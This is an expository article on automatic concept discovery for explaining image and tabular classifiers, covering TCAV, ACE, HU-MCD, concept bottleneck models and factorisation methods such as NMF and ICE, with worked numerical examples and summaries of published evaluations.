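# Automatic concept discovery for explaining machine-learning models, from images to tabular data

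## What concept-based explanations are and why concepts need discovering

A concept-based explanation accounts for a trained machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of ideas people recognise, such as stripes, wheels or bone spurs, whereas older kinds of explanation use the individual numbers the model takes in. The approach is a branch of explainable AI, the study of why models produce the outputs they do. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers from the late 2010s and later extended it to text and tabular data. The early methods needed a person to think of each concept and supply labelled examples of it. In concept discovery, an algorithm finds candidate concepts in the model and its data without those labels, and people interpret them afterwards.

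The word "concept" has no settled definition. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) applies it to human-defined attributes, clusters of similar samples, representative training examples and fragments of text descriptions. In all these uses, a concept is a unit of explanation larger than a single input feature, such as an object part in an image or a combination of column values in a table.

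### One prediction, explained twice

Suppose a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) labels a photograph "police van". The most common way to explain the result is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. A photograph's features are its pixels, so the numbers form a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. A loan application's features are table columns such as income, debt and age, so each column gets a number. Some attribution methods alter the features and measure how the output changes. Others calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in that feature.

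A heat map that highlights the lower half of the van shows which area influenced the prediction, but not whether the wheels, the dark colour or the road surface had the effect. It also covers only one photograph, so learning about police vans in general requires looking through many maps and forming an impression. A concept-based explanation could show that wheels and the police logo matter to the class "police van" as a whole. For the loan model, it might identify low income combined with high debt, a pattern that readers would otherwise have to piece together from two separate column scores.

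Saliency maps can badly mislead people about what a network relies on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the origin of most later concept methods. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the picture, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then estimated what each network relied on by testing it on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. Fifty people recruited online studied saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The paper's concept scores did track the estimated truth, but Kim and colleagues never asked people to read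 those scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for concepts.

### A concept as a direction

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that produced those scores, uses the numbers computed inside a neural network. A network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the last layer produces one score per class. The list a layer produces for an input is called that input's activations at that layer. These activations can be treated as coordinates, which give each photograph a position in the layer's activation space.

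To find stripes in that space, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The classifier computes w · a + b for an activation vector a, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and labels the photograph "striped" when the result is positive. The boundary is where w · a + b = 0. If a and a′ both lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary, and it points towards the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is w scaled to length one.

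An accurate separator shows only that the layer encodes stripes. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat it as a separate question whether the network uses them for its prediction, and for that the method turns to derivatives. Let a(x) be the activations for input x, and let h be the rest of the network, from this layer up to the score for "zebra". If one nudges the activations a small distance ε along v, the zebra score changes at the rate

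S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where ∇h, the gradient, lists the derivative of the zebra score with respect to each activation. S(x) is a directional derivative. When it is positive, a shift towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this happens:

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

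A layer with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the striped photographs cluster around (4, 5) and the random ones around (1, 1). The line halfway between the clusters, at right angles to the line that joins them, is 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 19.5. Its normal is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as h = a₁a₂ − 2a₂, whose gradient is (a₂, a₁ − 2). Four zebra photographs then give these values:

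| Photograph | Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.40 |
| B | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 1.00 |
| C | (0.5, 2.1) | (2.1, −1.5) | 0.06 |
| D | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | −1.00 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph C counts as much as A, although C's derivative is less than a twentieth of A's. If we keep the same network and striped photographs but draw a different batch of random photographs, centred on (1.2, 1), the normal becomes (2.8, 4), or roughly (0.57, 0.82) after scaling. C's derivative then falls just below zero, and the score drops to 0.5.

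### Telling a real score from a chance one

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, yield a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can score very high. If h were linear in the activations, every photograph would have the same gradient, and every CAV not exactly perpendicular to that gradient would score either 0 or 1. A single score of 1 is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters to the model.

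Kim and colleagues guard against this by retraining the CAV, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random photographs each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected from random directions, which help the class as often as they hurt it. They halve the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses, and they discard any concept that fails. In their zebra analysis, "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed the test. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* shows a smaller version with 50 images per set and ten random sets, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" pass and "dotted" again fails.

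A concept can pass the test with only a weak effect, because with hundreds of runs a t-test can reliably distinguish a mean of 0.55 from 0.5. The test also cannot detect faults in the striped photographs, because they stay the same while the random ones change. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. Such a CAV could be stable and still reflect clothing more than running a company.

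Another problem is the instability of photograph C. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and they confirmed the pattern on images, text, tables and image–text models. The TCAV score often remains unstable as N grows, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives, and derivatives close to zero keep changing sign. Wenkmann and Garreau suggest averaging over many runs with a modest N in each.

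Schnoor and colleagues dispute that remedy, because splitting a fixed stock of random examples into batches makes each CAV noisier. They would train one CAV on all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded value, Φ(S(x)/τ), where τ is the standard deviation that sampling noise in the CAV causes in S(x) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative of zero counts as one half, and one far above the noise counts as nearly 1. If the noise is Gaussian, the value can be read as the probability that the true derivative is positive. Either way, a single-run score near the middle of the scale is a poor basis for ranking concepts.

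### The price of examples and the limits of guessing

All of this requires a set of examples for each concept, though the set can be small. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to find that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell", apparently because people often hold dumbbells in photographs. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an open-source explanation library, uses 120 per concept, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, at about 50. Fifty pictures of stripes are easy to collect, but gathering fifty eye scans that show a particular lesion takes a specialist's time, and the analyst needs a new set for every concept on the list.

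The other difficulty, which money would not remove, is that someone has to think of a concept before testing it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". For example, a network might recognise zebras partly by the dry grass behind them. If nobody tests grass, stripes still score well and the analysis looks complete.

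People sometimes guess the right concepts. Kim and colleagues used signs that doctors look for to test a model that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade scored high for the mild grade, which was consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The finding depended on the aneurysm being one of the signs doctors look for.

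Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They argue that some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and that researchers who look for familiar ideas inside a network are prone to confirmation bias. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found to correlate with sentiment in text. With such a familiar name, it is easy to assume without checking that the unit matches the human concept of sentiment.

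The best evidence that concepts need discovering comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts and got better at solving such positions. The study was small, but it suggests that a network can contain useful ideas that leading experts would not have known to test for.

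### Explaining a finished model or building the concepts in

TCAV is a post hoc method, which means it applies to an already trained model and leaves that model unchanged. The alternative is to build concepts into the model. In its basic form, a concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a short list of concept scores and f makes its prediction from those scores alone (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020, *Concept Bottleneck Models*).

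Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Their best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than an ordinary network on the x-rays, but on the birds the best one misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. A user can also overrule a concept score and see the prediction change. When the researchers replaced just two concept scores per x-ray with the true values, the typical error in the severity grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Post hoc analysis doesn't offer a clean way to do this, because it is unclear how to edit a network's activations so that only one concept changes.

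They also trained linear probes, the same kind of classifier that yields a CAV, on the ordinary bird network. The probes got 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. So practitioners who know which concepts they want can get more accurate concept predictions by training on them. But this requires concept labels for the training data, which in the x-ray case meant radiologists' readings in a collection of more than 36,000 data points. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of bottleneck models, that fully annotated data of this kind rarely exist in practice.

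Some newer designs use other models for the labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model writes the list of concepts and an image–text model scores how well each picture matches each concept. This saves human labour, but the list still consists of things that already have names. Any bottleneck model is also a new model, so it is of little help to someone who has to explain the decisions of one already in use.

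### Four steps from activations to an explanation

Discovering concepts in an existing model therefore means starting from its activations. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a paper on an open-source library for explaining language models, divide the work into four steps, which serve equally well for images and tables:

1. Collect activations. The analyst splits the model at a chosen layer, runs a dataset through the first part and stores the activations.
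2. Build a set of concepts. A second, simpler model looks for recurring patterns in the stored activations. It may group them into clusters, as Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE does with pieces of images, or rebuild them from a large stock of learned features, as a sparse autoencoder does.
3. Interpret the concepts. Each pattern starts out as a bare direction or cluster, and a person or a language model gives it a description, usually after looking at the inputs that express it most strongly.
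4. Score their importance. A calculation such as the directional derivative estimates how much each concept contributes to the output.

In TCAV, the analyst completes the second and third steps together, because the example images, such as a folder of striped photographs, are already labelled with the concept they show. A discovered concept has no name until the third step, and that name can be wrong even when the pattern is real and its importance score is accurate.

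## Finding concepts by cutting up images and clustering the pieces

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, automatically assembles the example pictures that TCAV requires a person to collect. It takes a trained image classifier and some photographs of one class, cuts the photographs into pieces, and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. ACE treats each group as a set of examples of one concept and computes its TCAV score.

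### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have, rather than defining "concept". The first is meaningfulness, which means that each example of a concept should make sense on its own and different people should attach similar meanings to it. A patch showing a tyre can be meaningful in this sense, unlike a single pixel. The second is coherency, which means that the examples of a concept should look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts. The third is importance, which means that the concept must be present for the network to classify members of the class correctly.

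A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper called these requirements ill-defined and inconsistent. The reviewer noted that cars are a meaningful concept but can look very different from one another, so requiring coherency may exclude some meaningful concepts. This objection applies to ACE because it groups pieces by resemblance, which suits recurring textures and object parts better than concepts whose examples share a purpose but look different.

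The importance requirement is also stricter than the TCAV score ACE uses to check it. The score measures how the output responds to a small change towards the concept, whereas the requirement concerns what happens when the concept is missing. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts separately, by removing them from photographs.

### From 50 photographs to 25 clusters

In their main experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues used ACE to explain Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They drew 50 training photographs from each of 100 randomly selected classes. They found 50 sufficient because TCAV works with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and the typical concepts of a class recur in many of its photographs. A concept that appears in one photograph out of 25 would appear only about twice among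 the 50, so ACE would probably miss it.

ACE cuts up each photograph with SLIC, an algorithm that divides a picture into compact patches of similar colour. SLIC uses no information about objects, so its pieces are cruder than those of a neural network trained to outline them. But it is fast and works at any resolution, which most such networks could not do at the time. Concepts come in different sizes, so ACE cuts each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 pieces to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. This gives up to 145 pieces per photograph and 7,250 per class. The pieces overlap because every pixel belongs to one piece at each resolution, so the same tyre can enter the pool three times.

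ACE uses the network, rather than a person, to judge which pieces look alike. Earlier research found that distances between activations in the late layers of networks trained on ImageNet are a good measure of visual similarity. The network accepts only complete images of a fixed size, so ACE fills the area around each piece with grey and stretches the result to that size, ignoring its proportions. The grey has a pixel value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. ACE then records the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues judged this layer the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching textures and colours, and later ones, which are better at matching objects.

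The next step is k-means clustering, which looks for K centres m₁, …, m_K that keep the total squared distance between the pieces' activations and their nearest centres small:

Σₖ Σ_{a in cluster k} ‖a − mₖ‖²

K-means starts from provisional centres, assigns each piece to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats until the assignments settle. ACE uses 25 clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues got their best results from k-means, but they also tried two algorithms that do not fix the number of clusters in advance. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which then needed merging.

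K-means assigns every piece to a cluster, even pieces that resemble no others. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 pieces nearest to each cluster's centre and discards the rest.

### Filtering and scoring the clusters

Some coherent clusters have little to do with the class. One photograph with a large lawn can supply dozens of similar grass pieces, which form a tight cluster even if no other photograph shows grass. To remove such clusters, ACE keeps a cluster only if it passes at least one of three rules:

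- its pieces come from more than half of the photographs;
- its pieces come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more pieces than photographs in the sample;
- it has more than twice as many pieces as there are photographs in the sample.

Four invented clusters show what this means for 50 photographs:

| Cluster | Pieces | Photographs they come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
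| Tyres | 45 | 30 | Kept: more than 25 photographs |
| Windows | 80 | 15 | Kept: more than 12.5 photographs and more than 50 pieces |
| Sky | 120 | 10 | Kept: more than 100 pieces |
| Grass | 90 | 5 | Removed |

The paper describes these filters after the cut to 40 pieces, but they cannot work in that order. No cluster would have more than 50 or 100 pieces after the cut, so the last two rules would never apply, and the windows and the sky would be discarded along with the grass. Anyone who reimplements ACE should therefore apply the rules to the cluster sizes from before the cut.

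Even so, the filters are lenient. If SLIC returns all 7,250 pieces, the average cluster has 290, nearly three times the number required to pass on size alone. A single photograph can contribute up to 145 pieces, so a photograph of almost nothing but grass could produce a surviving cluster by itself. Recording how many photographs each concept comes from would reveal such clusters.

TCAV then scores the surviving clusters. The instructions for the public code, *ACE*, recommend more than 20 sets of random images for the comparison. The random images are whole photographs, but the concept examples are pieces surrounded by grey padding, so the linear classifier behind the CAV may separate the two groups partly by the padding. As with the suits and ties in the "CEO" pictures, using new random photographs would not reveal the problem.

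Other users of ACE have chosen different settings. The example command for the public code runs another network, GoogleNet, and takes activations from a layer called "mixed4c". *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, also uses a layer of that name and keeps the 50 photographs and three resolutions, but makes only 10 clusters by default. So the number of concepts in an ACE explanation depends heavily on how many clusters the analyst chose, and is weak evidence of how many concepts the network uses.

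### How people judged the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency with an intruder task, in which 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. On average, participants answered 14.9 of the ACE questions and 14.6 of the hand-labelled ones correctly.

Both scores were so close to the maximum that the task was too easy to show which kind of concept is more coherent. ACE may also have had an advantage, since it keeps only the pieces nearest to the centre of a cluster, while people may well give the same label to pictures that look quite different. The result does establish that ACE's groups are not random, at least for this network.

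The test of meaningfulness asked 30 participants to compare four pieces of one concept with four random pieces from the same class and choose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most frequent word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most frequent words.

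The agreement on names is less impressive than the other figures, but it matters more to someone reading an explanation. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Most of them evidently recognised the same thing in the pieces, but a network that relies on faces may behave differently from one that relies on whole people. The paper gives no comparable figure for hand-labelled concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from ACE and how much from asking for a single word.

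### Whether the network relies on the concepts

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes, cut them up as before, and assigned each piece to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed concepts from the photographs in order of TCAV score, starting with the highest. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. In the opposite test, they started with no concepts and added them in the same order, and the top five recovered about 80% of the original accuracy.

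Removal tests whether the concepts are necessary, and addition tests whether they are sufficient. The tests don't fully separate a concept's importance from its size. Five concepts can cover much of a photograph, and any classifier will struggle when most of the picture is gone. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results for random and reversed orders, which helps, but removing a high-ranking concept could still lower accuracy more because it covers more pixels.

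Another experiment tested whether the pieces need to be in the right arrangement. For each class, the researchers made 100 images by scattering examples of the four most important concepts at random over a blank image. The network labelled more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 of the classes, and over 40% in more than half of the classes. Ghorbani and colleagues put the chance rate at 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%; the results are far above either figure. For many classes, then, the network seems to rely more on texture, such as a zebra's skin, than on shape, which agrees with other research on such networks. Because the pieces came from training photographs, some of the success may reflect patches the network had seen before.

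ACE's most useful output was a concept few people would have thought to test, the players' jerseys, which ranked above the ball for the class "basketball". The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they inspected. Other results were closer to what people would expect. For police vans, the lettering mattered but the asphalt beneath the van did not, and for carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

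The jersey result is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not show how the network would label a game played in plain T-shirts. Checking that requires photographs of such games.

### How ACE fails

Bad cuts are the easiest failure to spot because the pieces look wrong. SLIC can return a fragment with no recognisable content, or one that mixes several objects. For example, *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) applied the official ACE code to a network trained on QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches. SLIC mostly cut out empty space or a large chunk of the drawing, and almost all the resulting concepts were meaningless. The one partial exception was for the class "ant", where two pieces showed a flat blob with small tentacles.

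Near-duplicate concepts are harder to interpret. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or they should count as one concept. The choice of K also matters, since k-means will split the ocean segments into several clusters if K is larger than needed. A reader who counts the concepts would then overestimate how many different things the network uses.

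ACE can also fail when distances between the network's activations don't match visual similarity. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* tested ACE on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, using a network trained on them. The experimenters tried 3 to 15 pieces per photograph and 5 to 25 clusters, and settled on 5 pieces and 12 clusters. The resulting concepts had almost no consistency, mixing patches of background with random parts of the object. The paper's explanation is that activation distances have been shown to match visual similarity only for certain networks trained on ImageNet. The small size of the pieces may also have contributed, since a fifth of such a photograph contains only about 200 pixels.

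In the original experiments, incoherent concepts had low TCAV scores or none, and never reached the top five in any of the 100 classes. But the incoherent concepts from CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw were the three with the highest scores for their class. A high score is therefore no evidence that a cluster is coherent, so an analyst working with a new network has to look at the image pieces.

Ghorbani and colleagues note that a network can represent things similarly even when people don't see them as similar. A cluster that looks like a jumble could therefore be a clustering error or a real regularity in the network that people cannot see. ACE cannot distinguish between the two.

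The fourth failure comes from how ACE prepares the pieces. If a photograph is 299 × 299 pixels, the input size for Inception-V3, each of its 80 pieces covers about 1,100 pixels on average, roughly a 33 × 33 square, and ACE enlarges it about ninefold in each direction. The network receives a blurred, possibly distorted patch surrounded by grey, unlike the images it was trained on. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the resizing works well in practice, and it let ACE group two car windows into the same concept even though one was twice as big as the other. But they add that the similarity measure works best with networks that are robust to changes in scale and proportion.

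The grey filling is a separate problem because a network can respond to its colour or outline as well as to the piece. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists this bias among ACE's weaknesses in a comparison with CRAFT, a later method that avoids the filling by using square patches. The bias is hard to see in ACE's output because two pieces may share a cluster only for being long and thin with large grey margins, and a person looking at them will still find some resemblance to name.

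### Better cuts and masks in place of grey

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, try to fix both how images are cut up and how the pieces are padded. Their method, HU-MCD, builds on MCD, an earlier method that finds concepts in a network's activations without cutting up the images.

HU-MCD replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-annotated outlines. SAM's pieces tend to follow the edges of real objects and parts. The researchers used 400 photographs per class, kept SAM's finest division of each, and ignored pieces that covered less than 1% of the photograph. They set the number of clusters to the average number of pieces per photograph, so it depends on the data instead of being fixed at 25.

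To avoid grey filling and stretching, HU-MCD uses a masking technique for convolutional networks, whose activations each depend on a small window of the previous layer. The technique passes the piece's outline through the network along with the photograph. At each layer, it discards activations that depend only on the area outside the outline, so the network in effect runs on an irregularly shaped image.

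Windows along the edge of a piece need special treatment because they contain both visible and hidden pixels. The original version of the technique fills the border with averages of neighbouring visible pixels. SAM's outlines fit so tightly that this could turn a tyre into a uniform patch with no shape. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore let the first layer process the unmasked photograph and apply the mask from then on, which leaves a narrow band of context around the piece. If a piece covers more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink its outline slightly, because a large piece of sky could otherwise reveal the shape of the aeroplane in front of it. They describe this approach as pragmatic and admit it has flaws.

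HU-MCD also clusters the pieces differently, using sparse subspace clustering. This groups pieces whose activation vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, meaning that combinations of the same few directions can produce them all. A concept is then a small set of directions, rather than a single direction as in TCAV. According to the supplement to the HU-MCD paper, the researchers followed ACE in keeping clusters with more than 50 pieces. But ACE's limits grow with the number of photographs, and the corresponding limit for 400 photographs would be 400 pieces.

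Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants and ten ImageNet classes. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to, marked which concepts they could recognise, and described those in one or two words. To measure agreement, the researchers converted the descriptions into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings.

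| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and described uniquely within the question | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity between descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity between descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

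ACE scored 43% in the matching task, far below its 99% in the intruder task. The studies used different networks and classes, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Spotting an intruder requires only that five images look more like each other than like the sixth. Matching a new region to one of five concepts requires the concepts of a class to be distinct from one another, so near-duplicates lower the score. The matching task is also more informative, because it is closer to what a reader does with an explanation. Its absolute scores are probably a little high for all three methods, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which they took as chance level.

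They also repeated the removal and addition tests on 500 photographs, plotting accuracy against the share of pixels hidden to account for concept size. HU-MCD did better than ACE in both tests. When concepts were added to a fully hidden photograph, ACE did little better than a random order. This comparison is less fair to ACE than the study with people, because HU-MCD ranked the concepts separately for each photograph, while ACE used one TCAV ranking for the whole class. HU-MCD also changes the cutting, masking, clustering and scoring together, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from removing the grey.

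*FACE* (2025) also compares ACE with three methods that factorise activations. It uses similar measures, which give higher scores to rankings that put the most influential concepts first. On ImageNet photographs, ACE scored 0.69 for addition, while the other methods scored between 0.91 and 0.97. For removal, ACE scored 0.51, slightly above one of the three, ICE, which scored 0.48. ACE came last in both tests on a second collection of photographs, COCO. *FACE* defines these measures in terms of factorised activations, which ACE does not produce, and this may explain part of the gap.

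SAM's pieces are cleaner, but they make some concepts harder to find. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a competing method based on sparse autoencoders, describes HU-MCD as good at finding concepts like "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but weak on textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. A competitor has reason to stress such weaknesses, but this one follows from the design, because SAM outlines objects and their parts, whereas ACE's smallest pieces were there to catch textures. The experiment with scattered pieces suggests that textures matter a great deal to some networks.

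Both methods can find only concepts that occupy a region of the picture, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be difficult to extract this way. Both methods also assign each piece to a single concept, so a piece showing a zebra's striped leg can count as an example of stripes or of legs, but not both.

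## Finding concepts by factorising a network's activations

Factorisation represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a small set of concept directions, and learns both the directions and the weights from the data. It can therefore describe a patch showing a zebra's striped leg as partly stripes and partly leg, instead of assigning it to only one of the two concepts.

### One problem with four sets of constraints

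Suppose a layer has only three activations, and four patches from photographs of police vans produce the vectors below. The direction (2, 0, 1) stands for tyres and (0, 1, 1) for lettering.

| Patch | Activations | Tyre weight | Lettering weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Lettering | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Tyre below lettering | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Prominent tyre | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

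The two directions rebuild all four patches exactly. K-means with two clusters cannot, because it replaces each patch with the centre of its cluster, and the mixed patch has to go into one of them. Two groupings tie for the smallest total squared error, which is 4. One puts the mixed patch with the two tyre patches, while the other puts it with the plain tyre and the lettering. The second grouping leaves the prominent tyre by itself, even though that patch points in the same direction as the plain tyre. The grouping an analyst gets depends on where the algorithm starts.

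If the activation vectors are the rows of a table A, the weights form a table U and the directions form a table W, so that A ≈ UW. Each row of U is the code of one patch. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all look for the U and W that minimise

‖A − UW‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The methods differ only in what they allow U and W to be:

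| Method | Constraint | What a concept is |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each code has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The centre of a cluster |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | The directions are at right angles to one another | An axis along which activations are large or vary a lot |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and W contain no negative numbers | A part that combines with others by addition |
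| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes the codes, which are mostly zeros | One of a large stock of directions, active for few inputs |

SVD gives the smallest error for a given number of directions, but a small error doesn't make the directions meaningful. In the police van example, SVD also rebuilds the patches exactly, using directions proportional to (8, 1, 5) and (4, −7, −5). The first mixes tyres with lettering. To rebuild the lettering patch, SVD takes 1/15 of the first direction and subtracts 2/15 of the second, and this combination is hard to interpret as a description of what the patch shows.

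NMF cannot subtract, so it builds each patch by adding parts. Here it recovers the tyre and lettering directions, the only pair that works, apart from rescaled versions of the two. Without the lettering patch, however, the directions (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 2) rebuild the other three patches just as well, making "tyre below lettering" a single concept. We can expect NMF to separate two concepts only if each sometimes appears without the other.

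Fel and colleagues compared three of these methods on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD after subtracting the average activation. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired up the most similar directions and measured how far they differed. The ranges below cover the three networks:

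| Measure | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the size of the activations | 0.54–0.73 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Share of weights equal to zero | 0 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.95 |
| Instability | 0.38–0.43 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.04–0.08 |

NMF reconstructs the activations nearly as well as PCA and is much more stable, which is the main argument for using it. PCA may also miss a dog's head if every photograph of a dog shows it, because the head then adds little variation. Even PCA's reconstruction had an error more than half the size of the activations, so the concepts from any of these methods cover only part of what the layer encodes.

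### ICE: every position as a patch

Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) replaces ACE's cut-out pieces with the positions in a network's own feature map. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose late layers keep a coarse map of the picture. In ResNet50, a common image classifier, the last such layer has a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 2,048 activations at each. The network processes the whole photograph, so ICE needs no grey filling or stretching. It works as follows:

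1. Run photographs of one class through the network and stack the activation vectors from all positions to form A.
2. Factorise A with NMF. This is possible because most such networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero.
3. Put each concept's weights back into the grid. The result is a map of where the concept appears, and its average is the concept's score for that photograph.
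4. Illustrate each concept with the photographs that score highest, highlighting the areas where the map is above the midpoint of its range.
5. For a new photograph, keep the directions fixed and solve only for the weights.

The method is "invertible" because UW is a set of activations, so an analyst can feed it into the rest of the network and check whether the predictions stay the same. ACE does not allow this check because it discards many of its pieces. Zhang and colleagues ran the check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, predicting from the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2–5% for NMF and PCA. Each photograph had only five candidate classes, so the test was easier than ordinary classification.

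They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, a task that Grobrügge and colleagues later used to test HU-MCD. The participants chose correctly at these rates:

| Network and photographs | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

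NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only with Inception-V3. All three methods worked on grid positions, so the study compares their constraints but does not test ICE against ACE, which uses image pieces. The regions came from photographs that expressed the concept strongly, and weaker cases would probably be harder to match.

Some later papers use the name ICE for the PCA version, which Zhang and colleagues tested but did not recommend, so comparing published scores requires checking which version produced them.

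### When SVD gives readable concepts

In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found SVD concepts easy to recognise, which seems to conflict with PCA's poor results. They took one in every hundred ImageNet training photographs, averaged each photograph's feature map into a single vector, and decomposed the vectors from all classes together. Activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the prediction, so they ranked the directions by their influence on each class score. To measure this influence, they multiplied each photograph's activation along a direction by the derivative of the class score along it, and averaged the results.

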